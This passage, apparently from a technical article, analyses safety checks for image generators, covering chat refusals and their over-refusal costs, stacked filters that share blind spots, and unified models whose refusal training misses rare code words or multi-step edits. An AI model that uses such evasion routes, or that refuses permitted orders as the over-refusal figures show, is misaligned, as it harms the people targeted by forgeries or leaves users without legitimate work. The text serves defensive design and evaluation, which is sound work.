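| Prompts reflecting real-world use | 0.929 → 0.932 | 0.996 → 0.993 |

In the outside testers' conversations, chat refusals reduced unsafe results by about a third, from 4.5% to 2.9%, but raised over-refusal from 5.9% to 14.4%. The testers were deliberately looking for the limits of the policy, so many of their permitted requests were borderline. On the more realistic prompts, chat refusals changed each score by only 0.3 percentage points.

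Even a change that small matters for a service with mostly honest customers. Suppose the realistic scores applied to the poster service's 2,000 forbidden and 98,000 permitted orders a day. Chat refusals would then prevent 6 forged documents and lose 294 permitted posters. If a forged licence does 50 times as much harm as a lost poster, as in the earlier example, preventing 6 forgeries avoids as much harm as losing 300 posters would do, so the refusals do slightly more good than harm. Rounding in the published scores is enough to make that result uncertain.

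Outside researchers have found the same trade-off across companies. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced 1,800 harmless prompts that look risky, such as a request for a picture of James Bond's driving record, along with 1,785 harmful counterparts, and tested them on image systems from 2023 and 2024. The last column of the table shows d′, which measures how well a system distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones and is calculated here from the two refusal rates.

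| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 0.7 |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 0.5 |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 0.5 |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 57.2% | 1.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 0.2 |

Systems that responded safely to more of the harmful prompts usually refused more of the harmless ones too. The rank correlation was 0.898, where 1 means that both measures put the results in the same order. But DALL·E 3 through the API refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1-Pro, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to its text filter, which is based on a language model.

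The two DALL·E 3 rows are the most useful here because they share a generator, and ChatGPT adds a language model that can decline. The ChatGPT version refused more prompts of every kind, and its d′ was lower. This agrees with OpenAI's 2025 figures, in which chat refusals also added some safety but blocked many permitted requests. However, Cheng and colleagues suspected that the public product had stricter filter settings, and their results can't separate the effect of those settings from that of the chat model's refusals. They also tested the ChatGPT version on only 100 prompts per category.

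Systems sometimes refused a harmless prompt but accepted its harmful counterpart. One refused to design a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes but accepted a prompt for a realistic meeting where people chart such routes on a map. In the illegal activities category, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones.

Rewriting the harmless prompts to sound less alarming reduced that 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts in the category kept their original meaning. For example, if rewriting removes the word "licence" from a dog owner's order, she gets a poster, but it may not be the one she wanted.

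### When filters share their blind spots

OpenAI's image layer caught more than its prompt layer, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found the reverse with simpler filters in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*. They attached four filters to Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old generator, and ran 6,432 risky prompts through it, making two images from each. They counted a prompt as a failure if at least one risky image got through.

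| Filter | What it reads | Prompts with a risky image |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.0% |
| Keyword list | Prompt | 11.9% |
| NSFW text classifier | Prompt | 17.0% |
| Q16 | Image | 51.0% |
| NSFW image classifier | Image | 66.2% |
| All four together | Both | 8.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that risks are easier to find in a prompt, where a few words reveal them, than in a picture, where they can take many forms. Their setup favours that result because they polished the prompts to state the risk clearly and built the keyword list to fit the test's categories. They don't report false-alarm rates for any filter, so the list may block many harmless prompts. The image filters dated from 2022 and 2023 and covered few kinds of harm. The NSFW ("not safe for work") classifier cut explicit pornography from 97.6% to 17.2% but made almost no difference to images of weapons and fighting. OpenAI's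 monitor is a much newer and more general model, so the two results don't contradict each other.

The filters also missed many of the same prompts. If their errors had been independent, only about 1.4% of prompts would have produced a risky image with all four in place, but 8.9% did. Adding the other three filters to the keyword list reduced its failures by only a quarter. Two of the filters checked the same text and the other two checked the same picture, and only the keyword list was designed to find copyright violations. A developer therefore can't estimate the protection from a stack of filters by multiplying their miss rates. It is safer to do as OpenAI does, running every layer on the same test pictures and counting the pictures that every layer misses.

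An output check may work better if it has a specific question to answer. To score their images, Zhang and colleagues gave a small multimodal model a description of the risky element that people had found in pictures from the same prompt. With that description, the model classified risky images with 91.8% accuracy, well above existing detectors. A live service has no such description, but it can base a specific question on the customer's order. The poster service could check whether the picture would pass for a real driving licence, which is easier to judge than whether the picture is safe.

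### Whether an output check is enough

A developer could take these results as a reason to drop upstream refusals. Only the pictures that people receive can hurt the bar, and the output check examines exactly those. An upstream refusal is a guess about a picture that doesn't exist yet, and these guesses block a lot of dog posters. OpenAI's own figures partly support this, since chat refusals made almost no difference on realistic prompts and the image layer was the best single layer in both modes of Images 2.0.

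In standard mode, the output check still missed 87 images, or 2.8% of all the images in that test. A layer that read the prompt caught 60 of them, which reduced the share that got through to 0.87%. This is a good argument for an input check, but it leaves open whether the upstream model also has to refuse.

Blocking forbidden orders before the generator runs saves little money when the output is a picture. Images 2.6 costs $30 per million output tokens, ETV Bharat reported. If a poster takes 4,000 tokens, an assumption made here for illustration, it costs 12 cents. Drawing 2,000 forbidden posters a day and discarding them then costs $240, which is 2% of what the service spends on permitted orders. An input check has to run on all 100,000 orders, so it saves money only if it costs less than 0.24 cents per order. Refusing early saves more with video, because each clip costs far more and takes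 minutes to generate. Where creating the image is itself illegal, the check has to come before the generator, because an output check runs only after the image exists.

The strongest objection to relying on separate checks is that they can miss the user's intent. Suppose a customer tells the upstream model that his former girlfriend has moved to get away from him, and later orders a poster of a small blue house with a red door, to be mailed to her. The poster could be a threat, but a check that looks only at the picture would find nothing wrong with it. In its addendum, OpenAI conceded that people may use the model to harass someone in ways that only the victim would recognise. The upstream model has read the conversation, so it can refuse. A service could also send the conversation to its input check, so the objection supports keeping some check that has the context, which need not be the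 upstream model.

Other harms depend on facts that the picture doesn't contain, such as whether a portrait shows a real person who agreed to it. Cheng and colleagues found that images that violate privacy or discriminate can look harmless without the prompt, so they gave their automated judges both the image and the prompt. FLUX1.1-Pro, which they say relied on a filter that checks the finished image, refused 97% of harmful prompts about violence but only 10% of those about individual privacy. The DALL·E 3 API, which has a text filter, refused 55% of the privacy prompts.

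OpenAI's 2025 results by category fit this pattern. For erotic content, which is usually obvious from the image, chat refusals raised not_unsafe only from 0.971 to 0.979 in the outside testers' conversations. For violent, abusive or hateful images, where much depends on context, chat refusals raised not_unsafe from 0.914 to 0.952, but not_overrefuse fell from 0.917 to 0.795.

The poster service could therefore give its upstream model different instructions for different types of harm. A realistic licence is visible in the finished picture, so the model can give the dog's owner the benefit of the doubt and leave later checks to catch a forgery. If an order targets a particular person, the model should refuse when the conversation gives it reason to, because the picture may show nothing that later checks could detect.

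## Image models that contain their own language model

Some image models process the customer's message with their own language model, so a service can use them without an upstream model. In a unified model, one network produces both text and images, so it can decline a request by writing text instead of generating an image. Other generators use a language model only to turn the prompt into numbers, so they can't write a refusal.

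### The marker that starts an image

Janus-Pro, a unified model that anyone can download, treats a picture as a sequence of tokens, just like text. Its vocabulary includes a marker that starts an image and image tokens that each stand for a small patch of a picture. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested Janus-Pro's safety in a setup where the model produced 576 image tokens for each picture, one for each square in a 24-by-24 grid.

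Suppose the poster service replaces its upstream model and its generator with one such model. For the dog's licence, the model writes a short sentence of agreement, then the start marker, then the picture. For the licence with the false birth date, it should write that it can't help and then end its reply. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and the software picks one. The gate is therefore the probability the network gives the start marker, rather than code that a programmer can read. If that probability is 2% where the model should refuse, and the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the model will start about one forged licence in fifty.

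Some unified models don't have this choice. Harmon, another open model, has a drawing mechanism that always outputs an image, so developers can't train it to answer with text instead. Janus-Pro has the choice only in some settings. In its standard image mode, the software writes the start marker before the model produces anything, which has the same effect as forcing a tool call.

### Teaching a unified model to refuse

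In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) trained Janus-Pro to refuse, then measured separately whether it declined and whether it could still draw. They used pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. First they taught the model to draw feet in response to an expression so rare that a web search returned fewer than ten results. The expression represented a code word that some people use online but the model's developer doesn't know.

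For the refusal training, the researchers then wrote or generated 110 requests for images of feet, including some with deliberate misspellings, and paired each with the reply "I cannot generate images of harmful content" and the token that ends a reply. They paired 110 harmless requests with a sentence of agreement and the start marker. They trained only the language part of the network and repeated the whole procedure three times.

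To measure refusals, they sent each model 1,024 requests with the ordinary word and 1,024 with the rare expression, and checked whether the reply contained the start marker or the refusal. The models refused 89% of the requests with the ordinary word and none of the harmless ones. With the rare expression, the average refusal rate was only 24%. Two of the three models never refused the expression, so the third must have refused it about 72% of the time. A developer who doesn't know the expression can't test for it, and so can't find out whether the training has produced a model that refuses it.

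To measure drawing ability, the researchers inserted the start marker themselves, as the standard image mode does, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the pictures. The models still drew recognisable feet, so refusal training had changed when they started a picture without changing what they could draw.

Aerni and colleagues connect this to a more general weakness they call modal aphasia, in which a model can draw something it can't describe in words. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5, to reproduce nine film posters and, in separate conversations, to describe them. The pictures failed about 6% of the requirements on the graders' lists, and the descriptions failed 45%. They also trained Janus-Pro and Harmon on 600 portraits of invented people. Given only a name, the models drew the right hair and eyes, but their text answers about the same person were little better than guesses.

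A model can therefore link an expression to a picture without linking it to the word used in its refusal training. For example, the poster service's model might have learned from captions what a local nickname for a foreign residence permit depicts, but been trained to refuse only requests that mention an "identity card" or "licence".

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from modal aphasia, because Aerni and colleagues didn't train a comparison model that had also learned the expression's meaning from text. Such a model might have missed the expression too, because 110 examples are few to generalise from. A company with far more examples would probably cover more wordings, but only those that its staff can think of or that the models they use to write examples can generate.

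### Pictures compared with text

UniSAFE tests how often unified models produce harmful output when the form of the request changes. Lee and colleagues wrote descriptions of 781 harmful pictures and 1,226 harmful texts. They turned each picture into four test cases and each text into three, for a total of 6,802. A forged diploma, for example, can be the subject of a plain request, an edit to a harmless photo, a combination of two harmless pictures, or the result of four steps that each look innocent. Three language models rated the outputs, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.962 with those of human annotators, where 1 is perfect.

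They tested 15 models, or 14 if Qwen-Image and Qwen2.5-VL, which divide the tasks between them, count as one. The table shows how often five of the models produced something harmful.

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | BAGEL | Janus-Pro | OmniGen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture from text | 26.4% | 44.0% | 66.8% | 64.1% | 55.8% |
| Edited picture | 29.0% | 51.6% | 55.0% | – | 44.9% |
| Two pictures combined | 34.8% | 43.5% | – | – | 26.1% |
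| Picture edited in four steps | 31.3% | 53.9% | 60.2% | – | 17.4% |
| Text from text | 6.2% | 36.4% | 54.5% | 50.3% | 44.3% |
| Text from a picture | 5.5% | 26.5% | 46.1% | 22.6% | 32.8% |
| Text from both | 12.7% | 36.0% | 42.0% | 36.3% | 34.6% |

GPT-5 averaged about 30% on the picture tasks and 8% on the text tasks. Part of that gap may come from differences in the requests, since the harmful texts were not written versions of the harmful pictures and included topics such as cyberattacks. Lee and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for pictures and Gemini 2.5 Pro for text, so the Gemini column combines two models. OpenAI and Google have since released newer image models.

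Comparisons among the four picture tasks are cleaner because the tasks share the same 781 targets. GPT-5 and Gemini both produced harmful pictures more often through four-step editing than through a plain request. The poster service faces this danger when a customer turns a joke licence into a real-looking one through a series of small changes. OmniGen2's 17.4% on the same task probably doesn't mean it is safe. Lee and colleagues suspect that open models often misunderstand complicated instructions and draw something else, usually something harmless.

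The open models showed no sign of working safety filters. GPT-5 and Gemini did refuse, but every refusal on the picture tasks was an error message or an empty result, whereas most of GPT-5's refusals on the text tasks were sentences written by the model. Lee and colleagues suggest that the companies run additional filters during image generation. An outside tester can't see which component caused an error, but the result fits OpenAI's statements that separate checks do most of the blocking. So these products don't seem to rely only on a choice made during decoding.

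### Refusing in text and drawing anyway

*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced another benchmark, Uni-SafeBench, with 2,939 harmful requests in seven tasks. Three tasks ask for text, a new picture or an edited picture, and the other four ask questions about pictures. The researchers tested 16 models, including ordinary language models for comparison.

An output counts as safe if a judge model finds nothing harmful in it, either on its own or in light of what the user wanted. The next table covers six open unified models. Its last column shows a separate score for how well each model draws complicated scenes.

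| Model | Text requests refused | Safe text | Safe pictures | Drawing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JanusFlow | 1.4% | 16.2% | 76.2% | 0.318 |
| Emu3 | 2.1% | 17.3% | 70.8% | 0.346 |
| Janus-Pro | 39.8% | 63.5% | 66.2% | 0.358 |
| Harmon | 42.7% | 79.7% | 72.3% | 0.346 |
| Tar-1.5B | 50.3% | 87.6% | 68.7% | 0.364 |
| Show-o2 | 51.9% | 89.4% | 65.9% | 0.392 |

None of the six models refused any request for a picture. The models with safer text did not have safer pictures, which suggests that refusals in text don't carry over to drawing. Show-o2 refused about half of the harmful text requests and had the lowest share of safe pictures, while JanusFlow refused almost none and had the highest. The share of safe pictures is more closely related to the drawing score. The model with the highest drawing score produced the most harmful pictures, and the one with the lowest produced the fewest. Six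 models are too few to settle the question, but many of the safe pictures were probably failed attempts to draw something harmful.

Whether pictures were riskier than text also varied by model in the table. JanusFlow and Emu3 were much less safe in text, while Tar-1.5B and Show-o2 were less safe in pictures.

The zero refusals are also uncertain, because the judge was instructed to label pictures only "safe" or "unsafe" and may have counted a written refusal as safe. But Peng and colleagues attribute the zeros to the structure of open models, which generate images in a separate process that makes refusing difficult. In Janus-Pro's standard image mode, for example, the software writes the start marker.

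The rates also depend heavily on the judge. When the researchers repeated the scoring with a much larger model, the share of Janus-Pro's pictures judged harmful in light of the user's intent rose from 19.4% to 40.4%. UniSAFE, which used different requests and judges, reported 64.1% for the same model. These benchmarks are useful for comparing models within one test, but not for predicting how often a service would produce harmful images such as forged licences.

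A company that builds a unified model on a safe language model can't assume that the refusals will survive, even in text. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct handled 98.1% of the harmful text requests safely, compared with 66.0% for Tar-7B and 51.4% for Bagel, two unified models built on it. Peng and colleagues also looked at the first token of each model's reply to 630 harmful requests. On average, Qwen assigned 94% of its probability to tokens that typically begin a refusal, while Tar-7B assigned them 17% and Bagel less than 0.01%. The researchers don't isolate a cause, but they note that most current unified models get no further safety training after image generation is added.

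### Whether the model recognised the request

Lee and colleagues conclude that some models recognise harmful requests internally and still fail to block the output. This would matter to the poster service, because a model that knows a licence is forged could be asked for a verdict first. Their evidence is a self-awareness score. After a model has produced an output, it judges whether that output is unsafe, and so does an outside judge. The score is the share of cases in which the two agree:

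score = cases with the same judgement ÷ all cases

This score doesn't show whether a model would have recognised a request as harmful beforehand, because the model judges the picture after it exists. Correctly judging a harmless picture to be harmless also raises the score. If 60 of 100 outputs are harmful, a model that calls everything harmful scores 60%, about what most of the leading models in the study scored. GPT-5 produced the least harmful output but had a low score. Uni-SafeBench measures only outputs and refusals, not recognition.

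The poster service could test directly whether the unified model recognises forbidden orders. It would ask the model, in text, whether each of a few thousand past orders breaks the policy, then request the pictures in new conversations. Whenever the model draws an order it had labelled forbidden, it has recognised the request and drawn it anyway. If there are many such cases, the model's text answers would also be useful as a verdict on whether an order should be drawn.

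### Language models that only encode the prompt

A chatbot's language model turns the user's message into long lists of numbers (vectors) and then uses them to write a reply. When an image generator uses such a model as its text encoder, it takes the vectors from inside the network and passes them to a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into a picture that fits them. The generator never runs the step that produces text, so the language model doesn't write "I can't create a fake driving licence", even if it would reliably do so in a chat.

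Lee and colleagues describe two open models that draw in roughly this way. UniPic2.0 combines the language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. Its developers trained extra inputs, called meta-queries, to collect information from inside the language model for the generator. BLIP3-o uses the same language model, which its developers left unchanged while they trained only the diffusion part. Both models can also answer questions in text, but the diffusion part draws from the vectors, so a written answer does not stop it.

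Safety training changes a language model's vectors, so it could in principle change the pictures generated from them. For example, a generator might draw less accurately when a prompt's vectors lie far along the refusal direction, the internal signal that earlier work linked to refusing. This would probably give little protection. A model has to understand a request to refuse it, so the vectors for a forged licence probably still describe a licence. The diffusion model also learns to draw from whatever vectors its encoder supplies, even if that encoder has already had safety training.

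The available figures weakly support the same conclusion. In Uni-SafeBench, Qwen2.5-VL handled 98.7% of harmful text requests safely. In UniSAFE, 61.6% of BLIP3-o's pictures and 65.3% of UniPic2.0's were harmful on plain text-to-image requests, even though both models rely on Qwen2.5-VL. The two benchmarks used different requests, and Qwen2.5-VL did much worse on UniSAFE's text requests, which hide the harm in ordinary-looking tasks. Neither benchmark compares one generator with and without a safety-trained encoder, which would settle the question. The closest result is from Aerni and colleagues, in which refusal training left a unified model's drawing ability intact.

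### Rules outside the network

A service that runs a unified model can take the decision to draw out of the model's hands. Its serving code, the program that picks each token, can watch for the start marker and consult the gate before the first image token:

```
token = pick(scores)
if token is the start marker:
    if gate(conversation, reply so far) is not "allow":
        end the reply and show a standard message
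if token is an image token and no approved image has started:
    end the reply and show a standard message
```

With this rule, the start marker is only a request for a picture, like a tool call. The last two lines are needed because a model can produce image tokens where none belong. Peng and colleagues saw Tar occasionally do this in text-only tasks. The approval must expire after each finished picture, so that a second start marker in the same reply needs its own verdict. In an image mode where the software writes the marker, the service has to consult the gate first. The same applies to a model such as Harmon, which has no text option when it draws.

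The verdict has to cover more for a unified model than for a separate generator, because a unified model has no finished prompt that a judge could read on its own. The picture depends on the whole conversation and on what the model has just written. The judge needs all the text and images that the model will use to generate the picture, and a permit would need a hash of all of them. This conflicts somewhat with the advice to keep the upstream model's arguments away from the judge, since the service can label the model's own words as untrusted but can't leave them out.

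A generator with a text encoder has no start marker to watch, so the gate is the call to the generator, as with any separate image model. The verdict has to come from another run of a language model, which can be the encoder itself. The poster service could first run BLIP3-o's language model as a chatbot, ask it for "allow" or "deny", and use it as an encoder only after an "allow". This saves memory because the service doesn't have to load a second model. But a model built for another purpose may classify orders poorly, so the service should compare it with a dedicated model on its own orders.

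In both designs, checking the output can catch cases that a check on the request misses. A judge that reads text may fail to recognize the same rare expression that the model failed to refuse, but an image of a residence permit is recognizable whatever the customer called it.

These rules constrain only people who use the model through a service that enforces them. Anyone who runs open weights controls the serving code and can remove the gate, the judge and the output check. Refusal training is part of the weights, but it has no effect in an image mode that doesn't let the model choose between text and a picture. A developer who wants protection to last after release has to keep the model from learning to draw the forbidden thing. Aerni and colleagues point out that filtering the training data by caption only partly does this, because some forbidden pictures have captions that don't mention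 what they show.
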